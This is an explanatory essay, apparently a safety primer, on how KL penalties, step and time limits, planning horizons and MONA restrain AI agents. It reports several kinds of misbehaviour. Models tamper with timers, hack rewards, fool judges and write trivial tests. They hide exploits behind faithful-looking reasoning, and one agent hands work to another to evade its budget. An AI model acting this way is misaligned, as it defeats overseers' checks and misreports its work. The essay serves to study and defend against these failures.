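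A developer can also track the distance while an agent works. Before the software carries out any action, the developer runs the agent's model and the base model on the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to each token. This comparison covers only the text the model generates, so an agent that writes an ordinary-looking script to test thousands of patches may stay close to the base model throughout.

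### Penalties and limits

During reinforcement learning, developers can keep a model close to its base with a penalty. The model then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β is the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. The best solution is the exponential weighting from the "Goldilocks" theorem, with 1/β in place of λ, so a lower price leads to more tampering in the timer example.

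A KL penalty discourages distance from the base model but sets no fixed limit on it. Making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain moves the model ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives a fixed β of 0.05 for a current open-source training program. At that value, the penalty for the move is 0.35 points of reward, which is less than the gain if the behaviour turns a failure into a success worth 1 point. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that idealized training which starts at the base model can't move further than 1/β. Here that limit is 20 nats, well above the 6.9 nats this behaviour requires.

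Some older programs instead raised the penalty coefficient β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Cohen and colleagues designed a model that could not exceed a set divergence. They had found a fixed penalty hard to tune because a very high-reward strategy would outweigh it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning anything.

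### Rare behaviour is cheap

Even a strict limit on KL divergence from the base model can allow a large increase in a rare behavior. If training raises tampering from 0.1% to 5% of patches and shrinks the other two shares in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Best-of-2, the mildest form of selection, can move a model by up to 0.19 nats. A limit that always permits best-of-2 would therefore also permit this fiftyfold increase in tampering, although best-of-2 can at most double it.

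Chi-squared divergence separates the two cases better. Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

Best-of-2 can reach at most 0.33 on this measure, while the model that tampers 5% of the time scores about 2.4.

| Tampering rate | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
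|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (base model) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in ordinary behaviour. Let r be the correlation between the two under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the base policy's scores. Then

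true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

A higher correlation allows more divergence before the guarantee disappears. In the timer example, suppose that tampering does as much harm as an honest speed-up does good. The correlation is then 0.95 because the base model rarely tampers, even though the worst patch gets the top score. Best-of-2 and the model that tampers 5% of the time both average about 0.19 timer points. Because most pairs of patches tie, best-of-2 has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.09, which is low enough for the formula to guarantee a real improvement. The formula guarantees nothing for the model that tampers, which is in fact worse than the base model.

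Using the formula requires estimating the correlation r from a sample of the base model's behaviour. As with HedgeTune, that sample may contain no tampering. The correlation would then look perfect, and following the formula would mean applying no restraint.

Laidlaw and colleagues also question whether comparing policies by their actions is enough. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They therefore compared how often each policy reached each situation, using a second network to estimate the difference. In this simulation, penalizing that difference closed more than 80% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true goal, with either divergence. Penalizing differences in actions alone brought no improvement.

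The choice of divergence made less difference. In a chatbot test, the true reward was 16.9 with chi-squared, 16.8 with KL, 16.4 for the base model and 9.2 with no penalty. In a pandemic simulation, the best KL version did better than the best chi-squared one. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations for a chatbot that gives a single reply. The two can differ for an agent that uses tools, because a few unusual commands may lead to files or accounts that the base model would never reach.

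### How distance adds up over a run

The divergence of a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over runs. An agent that diverges from the base model by 0.01 nats at every step will have diverged by 6.9 nats after about 690 steps. That is enough for a behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand base-model runs to occur in every run of the agent.

If the limit applies to the average over all steps, the agent can use all 6.9 nats on one decision. A strict limit on every step prevents this, but the agent can still make tampering a little more likely at each step. Suppose the base model has a 0.1% chance of tampering at each step. A limit of 0.01 nats per step lets the agent raise that to about 0.8%, which increases the chance of tampering at least once in 100 steps from 10% to 56%.

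A whole-run limit closes this gap but penalizes long jobs. The stronger model in the timer example differs from the base by 1.21 nats per patch, mostly because it writes more honest speed-ups. Ten patches use about 12 nats, and a limit that high would also let the agent make a rare behaviour certain. If the developer instead allowed 0.15 nats across a run of 690 steps, the agent would have about 0.0002 nats per step, which is hardly enough to improve on the base model at all.

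Cohen and colleagues tested limits of 10 and 20 nats on how far a language model could move from its base model over a whole run. The model played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum, so with 20 nats the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little distance, because the base model is also likely to continue a silent conversation with silence. An AI judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat version 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat version 85%.

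When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without changing the total divergence allowed, the average divergence per token fell. Silence did not become less common, and in the 20-nat version it became more common. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

Averages per token are also misleading because divergence can be concentrated in a small share of positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, changed many more positions.

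A small fraction of the tokens accounted for the difference in score between the base model and one of the trained versions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model scored about 8% and the trained model about 25%. The team then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice at some of the positions where the two disagreed. About 38 substitutions per answer, fewer than 4% of the tokens, raised the score to 25%. When the trained model wrote the answers, substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens lowered the score to 8%.

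Suppose only 2% of positions change and the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token. The divergence at those positions is then 0.5 nats, and the total over a 1,000-token answer is 10 nats. A slight change in wording everywhere could produce the same average. A developer could look for peaks in divergence instead, but the substituted tokens mostly looked harmless. Even where divergence was high, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three.

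### Heavy-tailed rewards

A KL limit is meant to restrain an agent whose reward is wrong, but how well this works depends on how large the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but still too common for a KL limit to reliably stop the agent from exploiting them.

For example, suppose the base model's score exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers gains roughly 10 points on average and diverges from the base model by about 0.08 nats. A policy that scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers gains roughly as much but diverges by only 0.0013 nats. By exploiting ever rarer and larger errors in the score, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence close to zero, while leaving people no better off than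 the base model does.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because a policy so close to the base model does nearly the same things nearly all the time. The optimization usually just achieves nothing, and it does real damage only if the rare answers that differ are very harmful themselves.

Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps increasing true quality if the reward's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool one of these models and found some with higher scores, but a chat model was so unlikely to write it that writing it just 1% of the time would put a policy 13 nats from the chat model. However, they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true quality, and they expect that future rewards may have heavier tails. Bounding the reward removes the heavy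 tail, but some rewards, such as a score for speed-up, have no natural maximum, so developers would have to set one.

### Imitators that can't rule things out

Base models learn largely by predicting what people write, so their behaviour only approximates how those people behave. Suppose the people never tamper with timers, but the base model gives tampering a probability of 0.1% because it hasn't seen enough data to rule tampering out. A trained model that also tampers 0.1% of the time is at zero distance from the base model but infinitely far from the people.

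Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator. For every theory of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then start to maximize the agent's reward. The two theories make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. An imitator that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description must therefore give the longer theory some probability. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe (an invented figure), switching to maximizing its reward adds at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the agent's distance from the imitator. With more data, the events that remain unprecedented take more bits to describe, but this number grows extremely slowly.

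The proof concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, so it gives no usable number for a real model. The silent teacher example makes its conclusion more plausible, though. Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The base model seems to have given too much probability to simple behaviour that is unlike a human's, and training exploited this.

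Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It considers every theory that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true theory is among those considered, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people being imitated. There is no practical way to build such an imitator yet.

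### A penalty that hid the reasoning

In June 2026, researchers at UK AISI reported on open models they had trained on programming problems that were nearly impossible to solve honestly but had known loopholes. The researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway, with or without a KL penalty.

The penalty changed the reasoning the models wrote beforehand. In three repeated runs with Olmo-3-32B, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty, meaning the model more often exploited a loophole it hadn't mentioned. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the penalty raised the share of unfaithful reasoning from about 70% to nearly all of it. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total training signal.

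The researchers currently think the reasoning is unfaithful because the penalty also applies to the reasoning tokens. The reward keeps the model exploiting the loophole, while the penalty pulls its reasoning back towards the base model's usual text, which describes an honest attempt. When they applied the penalty only to the final code, the share of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning made nearly all the reasoning faithful. But the models that openly reasoned about their hacks also misbehaved about three times as often in other tests, so faithful reasoning may have a downside.

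This was a narrow test, with three easy loopholes that worked on every problem. A model that has to reason its way to an exploit would have a harder time hiding the exploit. It's also unclear how many leading developers use such penalties. Still, the result weakens the case for using distance to measure safety, because a model can reduce its distance from the base model by making its reasoning look normal without changing what it does.

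### How well closeness works in practice

KL penalties have often kept trained models usable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics with another small model as the judge. Without a KL penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and the larger trained model's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5%.

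When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty didn't help. The larger model scored about the same with or without it, and the smaller one scored 44% with it and 52% without. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams have dropped the penalty for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Another method did better than the penalty in both tests, reaching 67.8% with the judge. It doesn't limit distance from the base model, but steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward. A model can therefore move further from its base and still perform better, depending on the direction in which it moves.

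Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model close to its base model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, even without a penalty for divergence, it reached solutions nearer to the base model than supervised training did, and that models that moved less forgot fewer of their old skills. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that moved further forgot less.

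Shenfeld and colleagues' results are good evidence that staying close to the base model preserves old behaviour, but weaker evidence about new and dangerous behaviour. Their measure averages over what the base model does, so it mainly detects habits that the new model has lost. By that measure, the model that tampers 5% of the time is only about 0.05 nats from the base model.

All of this assumes that the base model is itself safe. Early base models could do little harm because they weren't very capable, but developers can now start from a model that is already a capable agent. If the base is the stronger model in the timer example, it tampers 10% of the time even at zero distance. The same 0.15 nats that raised tampering from 0.1% to 5% would then raise it from 10% to about 30%.

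Resetting the base has a similar effect. Some training methods periodically replace the reference with the current model, then penalize only the distance from the new reference. In Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, the best policy after ten such rounds is the same as the best policy under a penalty one-tenth as strong against the original model.

Moya and colleagues show that a KL limit restricts how much the rate of hacking can change, but not whether it goes up or down. Removing all tampering from the stronger model would take 0.11 nats, about as much as raising the tampering rate from 10% to 26%, so the penalty discourages both changes. They prove more generally that a method that uses only the model, its reference and the automatic checker's verdicts can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because those inputs don't show which accepted answers are wrong. Their own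 method uses audits to find out whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, it reduced hacking and increased the share of correct answers.

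## What do limits on steps, actions and time restrict?

To limit an agent's steps or time, the software around it keeps a count, such as turns of the agent's loop or seconds elapsed, and ends the run when the count reaches a maximum set by a developer. This requires no base model for comparison and no scorer to rank the results. These limits are simple and common, but the amount of work done in one turn or one second can vary widely.

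### What each limit counts

The usual unit for these limits is a turn of the agent's loop. In Anthropic's example of an agent that repairs three failing tests, the agent makes its edit and reruns all the tests in the third turn, so a limit of two turns would stop it before it changed anything.

The rule for counting turns can vary. One version of Anthropic's page counts the agent's closing message as a turn, although it calls no tools, while the other version counts only turns that use tools. With a limit of three turns, the agent would repair the code under either rule, but under the first rule it would stop before reporting what it had done.

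OpenAI uses the word "turn" in two senses. In its *Running agents*, a turn is one whole run, however many times the loop repeats. But the turn limit in OpenAI's software caps the number of passes through the loop. The default is 10, according to a copy of the software's reference published by Tessl.

Counting tool calls measures activity more finely. A spending limit caps the estimated total price of the model's tokens. Anthropic recommends this limit as a default for agents in regular use. But the same limit allows more tokens when prices fall, and it usually excludes the cost of programs that the agent runs on the developer's own computer.

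A clock limit ends the run after a set time. Aident's *Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max?*, a software company's troubleshooting guide, gives an example command that limits a run to 20 turns, 5 dollars and 600 seconds. The agent stops at whichever limit it reaches first.

Researchers who test agents also set limits, often a different one for each task. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that build and arrange three-dimensional scenes, allows 30 steps for placing furniture in a room, 60 for reproducing how doors and drawers open, and 80 for recreating a scene with several moving objects.

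### When an agent reaches the limit

In OpenAI's software, exceeding the turn limit causes an error. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer's post on the company's forum, describes one case. The agent seemed to have done some of the work, but the developer couldn't retrieve a final output or the last tool result, and trying again produced the same error. Anthropic's software also returns an error, with different codes for the turn limit and the spending limit.

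Stopping an agent with an error is sometimes the right result. *Max Iterations Exceeded*, a documentation page from the data company Narrative, describes the iteration limit as a safety net against agents that keep calling tools without reaching an answer. The limit also caps the cost.

A limit may cause harm by stopping the agent partway through a job. Suppose an agent has to switch off a shop's payment system, update it and switch it back on. If it reaches the limit after the update, the shop can't take payments until somebody notices.

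Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a copy to work on and applying its changes together once it has finished. They can also reserve the last few steps for cleanup, so that an agent with a 50-step limit has to start restoring things at step 45. Neither precaution can reverse an email or bank transfer that the agent has already sent.

A job can continue after it reaches a limit. According to notes on Anthropic's software at jc-aiwiki, developers should resume a stopped run with a higher limit instead of starting again. OpenAI's software can also resume interrupted runs. If the surrounding software resumes runs automatically, a limit of 20 turns only pauses the job briefly every 20 turns.

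### Why steps and seconds are unstable units

A single action can read one file or start a program that performs a million operations. In the timer example, an agent with 20 turns could test 20 patches one at a time, or it could use a single turn to run a script that requests 1,000 patches from the base model, times them all and keeps the best. The script performs best-of-1,000 selection in one turn, with the same 63% chance of tampering. A tighter turn limit would give the agent more reason to batch its work this way.

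How much work an agent can do in a given time depends on the hardware and on how efficiently the software uses it. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang et al., 2026) describes a planning system for robots that proposes several actions, scores them and learns from the results during the run. Efficiency improvements, including running on several processors at once, cut the system's time overhead by 55%, while its success rate fell only from 33.7% to 31.5%. A time limit chosen for the original system could let the faster one do up to about twice as much work.

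A time limit also counts the time an agent spends waiting for a long test or for a person's approval. An agent that waits for 50 minutes of a one-hour limit does much less than one that works for the full hour. An agent may also get less done per minute on a busy server, where other agents compete for the same processors.

Running more agents at once raises the total number of steps they can take, because each agent has its own allowance. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another during an incident in July 2026, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If each of those 1,200 had a limit of 50 steps (an invented figure), the group could take 60,000. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes an agent that passed its work to another with the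 same task and a larger budget, so the first agent's limit didn't end the work.

To limit the total steps, actions or time that a group of agents uses, developers need a single allowance that all the agents share. This is straightforward when one agent starts all the others, but harder when people launch agents separately and the agents find a way to work together, because nobody planned to count them as a group.

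### Human working time and running time

METR also publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can run. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

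The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 16 hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people 4 hours, 50% of those that take 16 hours and 20% of those that take 64 hours. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent is reliable on 16-hour tasks, and the formula doesn't include the agent's own running time at all.

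The figure of two workdays reported for the strongest agents on this benchmark is almost certainly how long the tasks would take people, not how long the agents ran. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, SuanNi's article about a METR report, states that the agents "ran for more than two full workdays". The two times can differ greatly, since the same article reports that agents finished in hours some programming projects that would take people weeks.

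Suppose an agent takes six hours to finish a project that would take a person three 40-hour weeks. It does 20 hours of human work per hour, so Aident's ten-minute limit would allow more than three hours of human work. A manager who thinks of ten minutes as a short trial may be allowing half a workday of changes.

A time horizon describes an agent's performance over many tasks, so software can't count it down during a run. But developers could choose which tasks to assign by how long they take people, for example only those that take less than an hour. This would keep the tasks small and may make them easier to check. It would do less to prevent shortcuts, because a person might need only five minutes to tamper with a timer.

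### How success changes with the limit

Tight limits can reverse the benefits of training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied small open models before and after training that rewarded them for the result of a whole run. They tested each model with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the maximum number of turns, and told it how many remained. The table shows the percentage of problems that versions of one model, Qwen3-4B, solved at least once in eight attempts. In the game FrozenLake, the player has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

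| Task | Model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, up to 10 turns | Base model | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| | Trained with the full limit | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| | Trained with varied limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| FrozenLake, up to 70 turns | Base model | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| | Trained with the full limit | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
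| | Trained with varied limits | 37.6 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

Ordinary training improved the programming result by almost 11 points when the model had all ten turns, but made it about 5 points worse when the model had only a quarter of them. The loss on FrozenLake was smaller, and two other training methods beat the base model there even at the tightest limit, so whether a tight limit turns the gain into a loss depends on the training method as well as the task.

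Zhu and colleagues put the base model and the trained model in the same situations and compared their next steps to find out why the extra turns mattered. The trained model chose the better step in only 46.8% of the programming situations, but in 67.3% when they inserted a wrong action just beforehand. Continuing from such errors, the trained model solved 38.5% of the problems and the base model solved 22.9%.

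The training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. A tight limit leaves the agent about as likely to make a mistake but gives it fewer turns to correct it. Zhu and colleagues see a particular risk in financial and database operations, where some actions can't be reversed however many turns remain.

Their remedy is to vary the limit during training, from a tenth of the maximum to all of it, and to give no reward for runs that don't finish in time. Across two model sizes and four tasks, this raised success at the tightest limit by an average of 7.5 points over ordinary training and largely prevented the decline in the quality of individual steps. But an agent trained this way gets more done in the same number of steps, so a limit that used to restrict it may no longer do so.

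Extra steps often bring no benefit. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, using four training methods and limits of up to 32 turns. With three of the methods, models trained and tested under a 4-turn limit scored about 5% higher than those with a 32-turn limit. No method gained more than 0.3 points when the test limit was higher than the training limit.

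The researchers attribute the worse results at 32 turns to unstable training on long runs, so these results aren't evidence that a finished agent does worse when it has more time. The questions were also fairly easy, and eight searches were nearly always enough. Even with a limit of 32 turns, models trained with two of the methods averaged about eight searches, and those trained with the other two averaged about four. Lowering the limit from 32 to 16 would not have restricted most of these runs.

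Hong and colleagues varied the step limit for a simulated robot arm that places objects in a cupboard. The arm fitted 51.5% of the objects with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100, so success seems to have levelled off at around 50 steps. With a limit of 30, the arm often ran out of steps before it had placed everything. They suggest that success dropped slightly at 100 because a generous limit encourages aimless exploration and gives early mistakes more time to cause trouble. That is plausible, but a drop of 0.6 points is too small to show that the longer limit was harmful.

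In a separate test on household tasks, Hong and colleagues tripled the step limit for a simpler version of their agent, which neither compared actions before taking them nor learned from the results. Its success rate went from 8.8% to 8.5%, because it mostly repeated the same failures. The full system succeeded 33.7% of the time and took about as long to run as the simpler agent with the tripled limit.

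*SceneActBench* kept its limits fixed and recorded how much of them the agents used. Among its eleven combinations of model and setting, those that used more of their allowance tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its allowed steps and scored 48.9, while GPT 5.4 on medium effort used 32.8% and scored 48.7. The highest scorer, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, used 34.3% and scored 50.2. Agents may take more steps because they're struggling, so the correlation doesn't show that extra steps lower scores.

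On average, each combination used either less than 40% or more than 68% of its step limit. Halving every limit would therefore have interrupted many runs in the higher group and left most runs in the lower group unaffected. Some combinations in the two groups scored almost the same, so the number of steps was a poor guide to how far each agent had got with the task.

These studies all measured success at the intended task, and none gave agents a flawed goal to exploit. They can help developers choose a limit that doesn't waste useful work, but not estimate how much harm that limit would prevent.

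### Three purposes of a step limit

A step limit can give an agent fewer chances to make a mistake, reduce how much it can optimize, or make people check its work more often. A limit that has one of these effects may not have the others.

A step limit gives an agent fewer chances to make a serious mistake in each run. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 5% in 50 steps and 39% in 500. But ten runs of 50 steps have the same 39% risk as one run of 500. The limit reduces serious mistakes overall only if the agents take fewer steps in total, or if starting afresh stops early mistakes from causing later ones.

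A step limit, like a token cap, restrains optimization only when the exploit takes longer than the honest solution. Even then, its effect depends on how the software restarts the agent. Suppose an honest speed-up takes 8 steps, exploiting a flaw in the timer takes 30, and the limit is 15. The limit would still prevent the exploit across five fresh runs, unless the agent can leave notes or files for the next run. But if the software resumed the same run for another 15 steps, the agent could complete the exploit.

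If a person reviews an agent's work every 50 steps, the agent never takes more than 50 steps without a check. The agent is supposed to continue after each review, so the total number of steps can be as large as the job requires, but the software has to wait for the person's decision before resuming.

Frequent review takes a lot of work. If 1,200 agents each take 1,000 steps, checking them every 50 steps would require 24,000 reviews. Reviewers also need to understand what happened since the last check, which is harder when one step ran a script that changed hundreds of files. If they approve everything out of habit, the limit provides no more protection than an automatic restart.

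### Harm that takes one step

A limit on steps, actions or time still lets an agent take the most harmful single action available, unless it stops the agent from acting at all. One command can delete a database, and one edit can loosen a safety threshold on an energy grid. If an agent does damage on its 41st step after 40 harmless ones, a limit of 40 steps would have prevented the damage only if the agent couldn't have done it earlier.

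People can prevent some harm that takes only one step by requiring approval for certain actions. OpenAI's software can pause a run for approval, and the notes at jc-aiwiki recommend a check that blocks dangerous commands. These controls depend on what the action is, so they can stop a deletion on the first step while allowing hundreds of file reads. However, somebody has to specify which actions are dangerous, and an edit that tampers with a timer can look like any other edit to the code.

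A single action can also have effects that continue after the agent reaches its limit. If the agent has started a program on another server, or scheduled one to run overnight, stopping the agent doesn't stop the program. A ten-minute time limit restricts how long the model works, but the program may run for days unless the developers find it and shut it down.

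## Is planning further ahead the same as searching harder?

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses actions, and its search effort is how many alternatives it considers. The two are easy to confuse because looking further ahead often means having more plans to compare. A step limit restricts how many actions the agent takes, but not its planning horizon.

### How the two are connected

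The simplest horizon is a fixed number of steps, H. The agent adds up the rewards it expects over the next H steps and ignores everything later. Alternatively, it can multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, once for every step of delay:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Unlike a fixed horizon, a discount factor above zero never cuts off the future completely. When γ is 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its value, but a reward of a million points would still be worth about 27 points now.

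An agent that compares every possible plan has to search more to plan further ahead. With b possible actions at each step, there are b^H plans for a horizon of H steps. If b is ten, there are 100 two-step plans, 1,000 three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Capping the number of plans such an agent can compare would therefore also cap its horizon.

Most agents can look ahead with less computation than checking every plan would take. Different plans often pass through the same situations, so the agent can reuse its calculations. On a board with 16 squares and four possible moves, there are more than 10³⁰ plans of 50 moves. But an agent that works backwards from the last move needs only 3,200 calculations, one for each move from each square at each step.

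With a learned estimate of future value, an agent can plan further ahead without searching harder. For each of its ten actions, the agent predicts the situation that would follow and uses a trained network to estimate how much reward will come after that. It compares only ten options, but its choice can reflect consequences hundreds of steps away if the network learned from runs that long. An agent can also compare thousands of options while looking only one step ahead, as best-of-N does with patches.

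### A harmful plan that takes three steps

Suppose the agent in the timer example needs three steps, rather than a single patch, to tamper with the timer. It has to give itself permission to edit the testing folder, then replace the timer, then run the new one. Honest work earns 1 point per step, while the harmful plan earns nothing for the first two steps and 10 points for the third.

An agent that scores plans two steps ahead gives honest work 2 points and the start of the harmful plan 0, so it won't choose the harmful plan even if it examines all 100 two-step plans. An agent that scores plans three steps ahead gives honest work 3 points and the harmful plan 10, so it will choose the harmful plan if it finds it among the 1,000 possibilities. If it compares only 100 plans picked at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding the harmful one.

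A cap on search would therefore help, unless training has made the model likely to propose the harmful plan. For example, if the plan has three harmful steps and the model has a 50% chance of proposing each one, then one proposed plan in eight is the harmful one, and a search capped at ten proposals would include it 74% of the time.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent won't tamper, either. The two-step agent chooses again after each action. If it gives itself permission to edit the folder for some unrelated reason, replacing the timer then scores 10 points within two steps, compared with 2 points otherwise. If an agent has a value estimate learned from runs in which tampering raised the score, the estimate will rate having permission highly, and the agent will seek permission without any other reason, even if it looks only one step ahead.

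All four combinations of horizon and search are plausible.

| Horizon | Search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Little | An agent that corrects a spelling mistake as soon as it comes across it |
| Short | Much | An agent that generates 1,000 patches and keeps the one with the best timer score |
| Long | Little | An agent that spends months moving a company's database to a new system, following the first plan it wrote |
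| Long | Much | An agent that simulates thousands of ten-year investment strategies before it buys anything |

Capping the number of candidates would restrain the patch generator and the investor but not the database agent. Limiting how far ahead agents plan would restrain the database agent and the investor, but it wouldn't stop the patch generator from tampering with a timer when that takes only one patch.

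### When a shorter horizon works better

A short horizon can improve an agent's results even when its goal is correct. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that build a model of the world from limited data and then choose the best policy according to that model. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Each problem has a true discount factor for evaluating policies, but the agent can plan with a smaller one, which shortens its horizon.

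An agent with a longer horizon is more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because its model is wrong, since more policies could be best under some belief about the world. When the discount factor γ is 0, the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the agent believes about what happens next. As γ grows, the best policy depends more on those beliefs. With 10 situations and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies, and for a large enough γ at least 256 of them could be best.

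Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ is at most

R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here γ* is the true discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, and S and A are the numbers of situations and actions. Π is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The best γ is usually between 0 and γ*, and it rises as the agent gets more data.

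In 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the best γ for planning averaged less than 0.65, even with the largest datasets. That is an effective horizon of under 3 steps, compared with a true horizon of 100.

Another experiment varied horizon and search separately. In RockSample, a standard test problem, a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. Before each move, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences of moves, up to a set depth (the horizon). For each number of sequences, the rover did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased with the number of sequences. So horizon and search are separate settings, but planning further ahead can make an agent perform worse unless it also searches more.

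These experiments involve errors in the agent's model of the world, not flaws in its goal. An agent with an accurate model and a flawed goal may pursue that goal more effectively over a longer horizon. If agents' models of the world keep improving, short horizons will lose their advantage, and developers who care only about performance will have less reason to use them.

### Restricting what training rewards

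*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent's training horizon to prevent reward hacking that needs at least two steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA, each step earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Later rewards don't reinforce the step, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

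The agent still carries out every step of the task, including those that pay off much later. But it learns to take these steps because the overseer expects them to help, rather than because they turned out to earn a high score.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

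In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that used only cash flow would average 0.4. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because they had learned to describe similar finances more negatively for some nationalities, and a monitor rarely flagged this. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on their performance.

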